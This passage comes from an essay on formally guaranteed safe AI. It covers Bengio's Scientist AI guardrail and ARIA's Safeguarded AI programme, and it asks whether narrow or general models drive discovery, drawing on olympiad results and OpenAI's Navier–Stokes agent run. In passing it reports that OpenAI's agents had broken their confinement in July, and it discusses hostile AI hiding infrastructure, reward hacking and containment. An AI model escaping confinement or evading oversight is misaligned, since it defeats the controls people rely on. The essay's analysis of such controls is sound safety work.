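| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
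| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have all audited | The same attacks, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every case |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
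| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The battery would score high on the verifier scale because its proof is a few lines long, but its world model and specification would be at about level 3. A theorem of pure mathematics belongs at level 5 for its world model because it makes no claim about the physical world. A good verifier can't make up for a poor world model, because a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only how the system behaves in the simulator.

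People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This avoids predicting anyone's behaviour, but it can make the system useless. A driverless car that had to allow for any pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment could hardly drive down a busy street.

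### Why a clever prover can't cheat

In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful AI do most of the work of making AI safe. Their argument relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. A more intelligent prover will find more proofs, but it can't make a correct checker accept an invalid one. People could therefore ask an AI they don't trust to design a system and prove that the design meets a specification. They would need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the design or the proof.

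Omohundro restated the idea in a LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson's critical 2024 post. He added that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, a forecast that turned out to be too cautious. People also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without needing to trust the prover.

Physical systems are harder to verify because the proof has to describe a real device. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want guarantees for hardware too, including for sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. The newsletter *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* names the specification and the checker as the two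 things people have to trust. For a physical device, they must also trust the world model, and a proof checker cannot establish whether that model is accurate.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a demonstration that he called a toy example. An automated method examined a neural network that had learned to add numbers, and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. A formal verification tool then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Addition has an exact specification, unlike most tasks people give large language models.

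### Scientist AI

Engineers can write down how a battery behaves, but nobody can do the same for a new disease or a financial market, so a model of these has to come largely from data. Machine-learning systems are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar situations. Bengio's 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" tries to avoid this by having the system consider many theories that fit the data, each weighted by its probability. To estimate the risk of an action, the system averages over the theories:

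P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and implies a 0.01% chance of harm, while a rival has a probability of 1% and implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the estimate from the more probable theory alone. If the limit were 0.1%, a system that used only the more probable theory would allow the action, while one that took both into account would block it.

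The system would have no goals of its own. Scientists could use it to generate explanations and judge how well the evidence supports them, and people would decide what to do next. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), it would estimate the probability that another system's action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

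This guarantee is weaker than the one for the battery. Computing an exact average over all theories is usually impractical, so a neural network has to approximate it, and the estimate becomes reliable only with enough training and computation. The right theory may also be missing from the list. And an agent that tries thousands of plans will tend to find some whose danger the guardrail underestimates, just as a search finds the errors in any learned scoring model.

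Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case for the guardrail, which Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes as an AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so it has substantial funding and a theoretical case but little evidence yet that the approach works.

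### Avoiding general agents or making them safe

Researchers in this field agree on the value of guarantees but not on what to use them for. Bengio wants a powerful system that is not an agent, though using it as a guardrail would make other companies' agents safer. Tegmark would make it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell a drug without them. This would stop general agents for now but allow them once someone could prove those bounds. Some of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples are powerful agents, such as a household robot and a "climate agent" that designs ways to alter the climate.

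Omohundro mainly emphasizes protecting the world from AI. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he focuses on infrastructure that AI systems can't break into, including the hardware they run on. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed this was potentially a huge problem, and said his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. That would take a degree of worldwide control that no country or company has today.

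Narrow systems are a natural fit for the role of prover in this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that learns only mathematics and computer science, and whose only action is to add proven facts to a library. It would know little about the outside world and have no way to affect it. Verifying a general agent might therefore depend on a system much like the ones advocates of narrow AI want to build instead.

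### Safeguarded AI in Britain

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by David Dalrymple. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. By April 2025, ARIA was funding nine teams working on real-world applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

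The programme then changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would deserve the money. This counts against the more demanding version of premise 3, because a funder that wanted specialised systems decided they were no longer worth building.

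ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications and moved to cybersecurity. The earlier plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, says that events have proved this wrong. In the same plan, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives the further reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by giving AI agents better tools for proving that software and hardware are correct.

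Eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, share £22 million. Under ARIA's current call for further proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. This is a sensible test because an attacker may find assumptions that a proof left out. ARIA has so far published aims for these projects but no results.

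The start-up HASH, one of the earlier teams, shows how much work comes before any proof. To study pharmaceutical supply chains, it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. It is still working with companies to build and test something they can use.

ARIA will release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train better models. He sees this as a benefit because a proof checker is harder to game than ordinary tests. But the tools could also speed up the development of general models, whether or not anyone uses the gatekeepers.

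### Can anyone model biology or society?

Dickson argues that guarantees of this kind won't cover the most serious threats in the near term, because nobody can model the relevant parts of the world precisely enough. In 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can last for years. A simulation would also need accurate initial data. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need a million times as much.

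The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds is similarly doubtful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that some of these proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but not overstated. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

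The first and third replies are right, but they don't show that anyone can get ε low enough to be useful. The second is less convincing because a plan can succeed using a model that is accurate only about what the plan depends on, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. An AI with a poor understanding of the world can also do great harm by accident.

Omohundro points out that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Another commenter replied that even a well-educated person could not use this theory to predict the different forms that ice takes under pressure without experiments to guide them. In practice, engineers rely on measurements and rough approximations, and add safety margins to allow for what they don't know.

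### Proofs about the model, harm in the world

A proof can also be correct but cover only a small part of the risk. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the risk. Perfect software would have been a worthwhile improvement, but it would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

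Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for modelling, but it also supports Dickson, because engineers made bridges safe with good estimates and generous margins, without proving that any particular bridge would stand.

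Somebody also has to confirm that the device in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks this would take intensive and continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would probably refuse. Tamper-proof hardware, which would still have to be built, could reduce the need for inspections. Ammann treats the problem as unsolved and lists it among the programme's research questions.

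### Who decides what counts as harm?

It is fairly easy to specify that a battery must keep 20 kWh in reserve. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, since the effects depend on who reads the advice and what they do with it. People also disagree about what harm is. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and anyone writing a rule against misinformation would have to decide whether that counts.

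Using a simpler measure in place of harm would invite reward hacking. Learning the specification from human choices is also a problem because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

Ammann suggests limiting how likely an action is to cause a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This would help in medicine, where untreated patients may also die. People would still have to decide which outcomes are harmful and how much risk is acceptable, so ARIA is funding research on how groups with different interests could agree on a specification.

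Harm to other people's systems is difficult to specify even when everything involved is software. A programmer in the LessWrong discussion accepts that a proof could show a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the program could harm any other system on the internet.

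Verification also has theoretical limits. Young proves in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so computer scientists believe they have no fast general solution. An untrusted AI could still do the slow search, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, because every correct "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Checking that evidence would not help if people had written the wrong specification.

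The best reply to most of these objections is to propose a narrower guarantee. A commenter on Dickson's post accuses him of attacking a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That requires a reliable way to recognise the listed sequences, but no simulation of the human body. However, Dickson is criticising another proposal in the same paper, which is to verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit. He is right that this is out of reach for now, but the narrower guarantee would be useful without it, as the commenter says.

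### Where guarantees could come first

Security-critical software is the best candidate. Engineers have verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle has been the labor involved. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that the proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or less than two lines per working day. AI that can write long proofs should greatly reduce this work. Adoption may be slower, because the volunteers who maintain much of the internet's software are wary of AI-generated code, even when it comes with a proof.

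Parts of chips and encryption software are also good candidates, since their specifications are often precise. Controllers for batteries, power equipment and some industrial machines could come next where engineers already have good models, but each guarantee would hold only under stated operating conditions. A whole power grid is harder because it depends on weather, markets and people. For driverless cars, a proof can cover particular rules or components, but nobody is close to proving that a car will never crash. Guarantees about the effects of a new protein, a medical treatment or a political message are much further away.

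Secure software would also help to confine the generator in a discovery system. Engineers could prove that the program between the generator and everything else passes on only candidates. The proof could cover any message the generator might send, so nobody would have to predict what the generator will do or agree on a definition of harm.

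## Whether strong discovery can do without general models

The weaker version of premise 3 is that strong discovery does not need general agents, and the stronger version is that it does not need general models either. If discovery needs a general model but not an agent, a company can confine the model to a fixed search loop, but anyone with enough access to the model can still use it to build an agent.

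### Three generators behind one verifier

AlphaProof's generator is a special-purpose network that Google DeepMind trained for Lean. *LAMP* (2026) traces this line of work back to GPT-f, a language model trained on formal proofs to suggest one step at a time, and to HyperTree Proof Search, whose training method came from the board-game program AlphaZero.

A general model can do the same job inside a fixed loop, as in AlphaEvolve. *Magenta* (2026) describes such a loop for olympiad problems, in which the programmers fixed the order of the steps in advance. The system reasons about a problem in ordinary language and writes a Lean proof, which Lean checks. A final judge then compares the proof with the informal argument and rejects the solution if the proof leaves out part of that argument.

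General agents decide for themselves what to try next. In September 2026, OpenAI used thousands of them to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

| Generator | What decides the next step | Example in mathematics | Check on the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose network | A fixed tree search | AlphaProof | Lean |
| General model in a fixed loop | A pipeline that programmers wrote | Magenta | Lean, then a comparison with the informal solution |
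| General agents | The agents, within their instructions | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort | Lean |

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way no matter what kind of generator wrote it. Adding a verifier therefore doesn't make a system narrow, and a programme that funds "AI with verifiers" could pay for any of the three kinds.

The first two kinds also overlap. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) notes that recent specialised provers, such as Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, are mostly language models fine-tuned for Lean and then improved with reinforcement learning. These provers have a narrow use, but they were built from broader models.

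### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and its companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, earning a silver-medal score. The problems first had to be translated into Lean. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* recounts that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over others. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

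General models overtook this approach within a year. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, according to Dawn (2025). Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which read the problems in ordinary language, and OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model. Five students beat both with full marks.

In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at a top maths contest. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants also got one. Xiaohongshu's system was a general model inside a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and earlier attempts. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that the harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to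 evaluate and improve them. The harness ran on a branch of dots3-note, a model that also handles images, video and audio, according to dots studio's *dots3-note Preview*.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) partly separates the model's contribution from the harness's. The researchers ran five models on the 2026 problems through the provider's website, the provider's coding agent, and their own harness, AutoFyn. Moving from the coding agent to AutoFyn raised the score of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, from 20.7 points to 32.0, but raised that of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol by only 2.0. In 18 runs across the two agent harnesses, the models below the frontier never solved Problem 3. A good harness therefore helped a weaker model a great deal, but the model still limited which problems could be solved. The harnesses differed in several ways, including their tools and running time, so the experiment can't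 show which feature helped.

Most of these systems wrote ordinary proofs, which had to be graded by people or other models, and these graders were not always reliable. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an official entry based on Nemotron, an openly available language model. The model that guided its search and a separate jury of models both estimated its score at about 32. The official graders gave it 30, one point above the gold threshold. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the guiding model and the jury both gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each. The jury added little protection because it missed the same errors as the guiding model. Lean would reject a proof with a gap, which is a good reason to keep the verifier even when the generator is a general model.

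General models also do well in subjects other than mathematics. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) applies one workflow, mainly with GPT-5.6, to four of the 2026 olympiads. The workflow solved all six mathematics problems in Lean and scored 30 out of 30 in physics, about 97 out of 100 in chemistry and 600 out of 600 in programming. AlphaProof could attempt only the mathematics problems.

Specialised training still helps. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports on Ultra-CC, a system that took the 2026 programming olympiad live, under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the students. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. Its developers started with a language model and trained it further for programming contests, so the result supports specialisation but not the idea that general models are unnecessary.

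### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. People use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the predicted speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

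On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the remaining problems. They were training a new model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its best public model at the time (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). They set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few easier ones.

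OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents worked on one of the easier problems for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to the others.

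A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean and check it.

The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite even as the speed becomes infinite. A force strong enough to drive the fluid to infinite speed would normally have to become infinite itself, but in OpenAI's solution the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and friction all become enormous and cancel almost exactly, and the force that remains is smooth.

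The search was expensive. The agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), or roughly 13 million per agent. Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's own estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

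According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the agents relied heavily on a method by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, but in the mathematicians' own work the combined force was no longer smooth, and making it smooth was the step still missing. OpenAI's staff also chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided when to move agents.

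Credit is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had spent most of a year on the same approach with help from AI models, and had solved the Euler problem with a smooth outside force in August. Buckmaster, who had put drafts into Codex, asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. It said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. If the drafts influenced the model, the agents' achievement would be somewhat smaller.

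Another objection concerns the outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the force as a controversial loophole in the prize rules, because many people want to know whether a fluid can break down by itself. Alpöge and Buckmaster settled that question on 20 November with a proof that needs no force, again using AI heavily and checking the proof in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, considers the general strategy clear but thinks the paper still needs a professional write-up.

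Both proofs came from general models, as did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced on the same day. This is strong evidence against the more demanding version of premise 3, at least for the hardest mathematics, but weaker evidence against the less demanding version. OpenAI's effort shows that general agents can solve such a problem, but not that a general model in a fixed loop would have failed with the same budget. Alpöge and Buckmaster directed their models themselves, at a much slower pace.

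OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, and they read a stored copy of the internet instead of the live one. A regulator could therefore allow general agents for discovery but require confinement. This would keep much of the scientific benefit, but safety would depend on confinement that OpenAI's agents had broken in July.

### Special-purpose networks on the same equations

Before general agents arrived, researchers were already searching for singularities with networks built for that purpose. Google DeepMind announced new singularities in September 2025 in *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics* (Wang and Blackwell, 2025). According to Quanta Magazine (2026), earlier searches had nearly always found stable singularities, which can form in many ways. Singularities in realistic fluids are more likely to be unstable, and these are harder to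 find because they form only if conditions are exactly right. The new method found unstable candidates, but in simpler equations than Navier–Stokes.

A year later, one day before OpenAI's announcement, another group released a candidate for the Euler equations without an outside force. They used a physics-informed neural network, which learns to produce a flow that satisfies the equations as closely as possible. The candidate looked stable in numerical tests, but Tao (2026) pointed out that a rigorous proof was still missing and might take enormous effort.

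An approximate solution leads to a theorem only if someone proves that an exact solution lies close to it. The November proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster has these two stages, first a numerical approximation and then a proof that an exact solution is nearby. A special-purpose network is well suited to the first stage because its error can be calculated directly from the equations. General models have the advantage in the second stage, which needs a long argument that brings together many parts of mathematics.

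Another specialised model looks for Lyapunov functions, which mathematicians use to prove that a system, such as a set of orbiting bodies, will stay stable. Live Science reports that the model succeeded on 10.1% of randomly generated problems, while earlier algorithms managed 2.1%. However, it needed a lot of human guidance.

### What comparisons of cost can tell us

A general model may beat a specialised prover only because its developers spend more. The fairest test would give both the same problems and the same amount of money, but most published comparisons match the number of attempts instead, or don't match anything.

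*LeanCat* (2025) tests systems on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with up to four rounds of attempts, solved more problems than specialised provers that had 32 attempts each. Its lead was largest on the harder problems. The agent was the more expensive system, though, if one of its rounds costs more than eight attempts by a specialised prover. The agent could search Lean's library for useful results, which accounted for a large part of its success. GPT-5.2 on its own solved only 7% of the problems in four attempts.

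Specialised provers are excellent on familiar problems but weaker on unfamiliar ones. Humanize Olympiad Agents lists Mistral Prover as solving 658 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems written in formal languages. However, "Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree" finds that specialised provers excel on certain benchmarks and struggle on broader ones, and LAMP cites similar results. Discovery usually means working on something unfamiliar, so the broader benchmarks are a better guide to how well these provers would do at it.

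*MerLean-Prover* (2026) turns a general model into a competitive Lean prover with no extra training. It matched the best published open-source result on the FormalQualBench benchmark, but its repeated planning and failed attempts made it expensive to run. Its developers suggest using a Lean-specific model for some of the work to reduce the cost. Narrow models could therefore remain useful as cheap components of general systems.

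The choice of general model matters too. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models in the same simple agent. Letting Claude Opus think for longer on each attempt improved results as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost much less.

For evolutionary search there is a test at equal cost. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. One method is ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs in much the same way as AlphaEvolve. The other two are deliberately simple:

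| Method | Problems on which it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | Problems on which it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts by a language model | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| A simple sequence of attempts that build on earlier ones | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 |

AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger. All these methods use general language models, so the test doesn't show how a specialised generator would have done. It does suggest that much of the success of evolutionary search comes from the language model, because a crude loop around the model often did just as well. But nine problems is a small sample, and *CodeEvolve* reports a contrary case. Its system fell well behind AlphaEvolve on a set of inequalities that seem to need very specialised constructions, and its developers think a stronger model or more adaptation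 to the problem might help.

General models are also becoming very cheap. In Cline's test, a DeepSeek model reached gold-medal standard on the 2026 olympiad problems for 12 cents. That price would be hard for a specialised prover to match.

### Where specialised models still lead

Weather forecasting is one of the best cases for narrow AI. In November 2026 the news agency AFP reported that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the center's own in the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and storm strength about as well.

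Geometry is another example. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) describes TongGeometry, which combines a neural network with a logical search. Its developers say it outperformed American systems on olympiad geometry while using less than half the time and simpler hardware. It also generates problems, three of which have appeared in competitions.

In materials science, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and MatterGen generates inorganic materials to match properties a scientist specifies. AlphaFold is the best-known case in biology.

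Each of these problems has a question fixed in advance, such as where a storm will be in three days or whether a crystal is stable. The input and output always have the same form, there is plenty of data in that form from decades of measurement or from calculations, and it is clear what counts as a good answer. Under these conditions a network gains little from knowing law or history, and its developers can devote all its capacity to one task. A general agent is more likely to use such a network as a tool than to replace it.

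Most of these systems are predictors, and their individual answers can't be checked automatically. A weather forecast can be checked against what happens, but only after people in the storm's path have had to decide whether to leave. Testing a predicted crystal means making it. When GNoME's results came out, other laboratories had already made 736 of its 2.2 million structures. Hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so this figure isn't a success rate. But chemists who examined GNoME's proposals found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

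A narrow search can also depend on a human idea to tell it where to look. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent rational solutions it has. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported in November that they used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Curves of high rank are so rare that the search would have been hopeless without a technique like this. Confirming a record is easy, because a computer can check that the 32 solutions satisfy the equation and that none of them can be built from the others. But no number of new records would prove that ranks have no upper limit.

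### The case against AI scientists

In May 2026, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, most of them at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, published *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, which supports the weaker version of premise 3. They argue that agents based on language models are useful assistants but can't yet run natural science by themselves, and that larger models and better harnesses won't be enough to change this. They exempt mathematics because a proof assistant checks a proof within seconds. In materials science, a calculation can take hours and gives only a rough indication of stability, and trying to make the material can take months.

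They give four main reasons. Developers tend to choose problems that are easy to measure, which may not be the ones that matter most. Published papers leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge that scientists pick up in a laboratory. Training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar answers. And most scientific benchmarks require one prediction, whereas a real investigation has to change course when an experiment gives a surprising result.

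They tested the third point by asking 12 frontier models from four companies to suggest new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. Each model gave ten answers per paper. For the materials papers, ten answers from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct hypotheses. Taking one answer from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. For biology, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Asking several companies' models is therefore a poor substitute for asking people with different ideas, although the experiment didn't measure how varied human scientists' suggestions would have been.

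Bisht and colleagues also cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their conclusions in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. The choice of language model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the choice of harness explained 1.5%. The harness had a much smaller effect here than AutoFyn had on GLM 5.2, perhaps because a harness can more easily help a model find mistakes in a proof than it can supply missing knowledge about an experiment.

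Advocates of narrow systems regard AlphaFold and GNoME as support for their view. In both cases, people chose the objective, decided how to test the answers and worked out what the results meant. This is close to what they recommend, which is that people ask the questions and software searches for answers.

The argument doesn't favour narrow models over general ones, though. The assistants that Bisht and colleagues approve of include general language models, and they eventually want fully autonomous AI scientists. Their evidence is also about the agents of early 2026. Developers could fix some of the faults they describe, such as missing records of failed experiments, with better data. One remedy they propose is using scientific simulators as verifiers during training, which would make general models better at science.

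### How a verifier trains a general model

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is the main way in which verifiers improve general models. A typical version works like this:

1. The developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as theorems to prove in Lean or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several answers to each problem.
3. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
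4. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
5. The program adjusts the model's internal weights to make the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.
6. The model then tries new problems, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

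If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

AlphaProof's developers used a similar method on a network that only works in Lean, and the network remained narrow. When the method is used on a general model, its effect on the model's other abilities depends on how well the new skills transfer.

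### How far the skill carries over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies that learned by imitating written solutions often lost some of their general abilities, while copies trained by reinforcement learning, which relies on verifiers, improved in other fields as well.

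Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a more uneven pattern the same year, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained models on six kinds of problem whose answers can be checked automatically. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on problems from other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they trained on those same tasks. This is probably because the models' original training included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning had more existing ability to bring out in those fields.

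More recent work is consistent with this. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained on data from a physics simulator became better at real physics olympiad problems that they had not been trained on. "Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree" mentions that researchers have used proofs checked by Lean to improve reasoning in ordinary language.

There is much less evidence about skills that have no exact answers. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, verifiers would do little to make general agents better at persuading people or running a company, but would still improve their programming and mathematics, the skills that matter most for developing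 more powerful AI.

Transfer also means that funders may help improve general models even if they choose verifiers for subjects far from AI research. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, mathematics and programming were among the skills that improved most easily from training on other subjects.

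## How much scientific and economic value narrow systems could deliver

Under premise 4, verifier-gated discovery would deliver much of the value people want from AI. Aguirre's claim that society would lose little without AGI is broader, because it covers tool AI of every kind. Keep The Future Human supports this claim by arguing that people have barely begun to use existing AI systems, and that many of the most capable systems, such as those for scientific prediction, are narrow. It also argues that the world already has millions of talented scientists, and Aguirre would rather give them better tools than replace them with digital ones.

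Aguirre responds to the concern about later cures by arguing that people can still build AGI once they know how to make it safe, and that almost everyone will benefit then. This offers less to people who are ill now. If general agents would have brought a cure forward by ten years, the delay harms everyone who dies of the disease in those ten years. The size of this harm depends on how much faster general agents would find cures than scientists with narrow tools.

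### What AlphaFold changed

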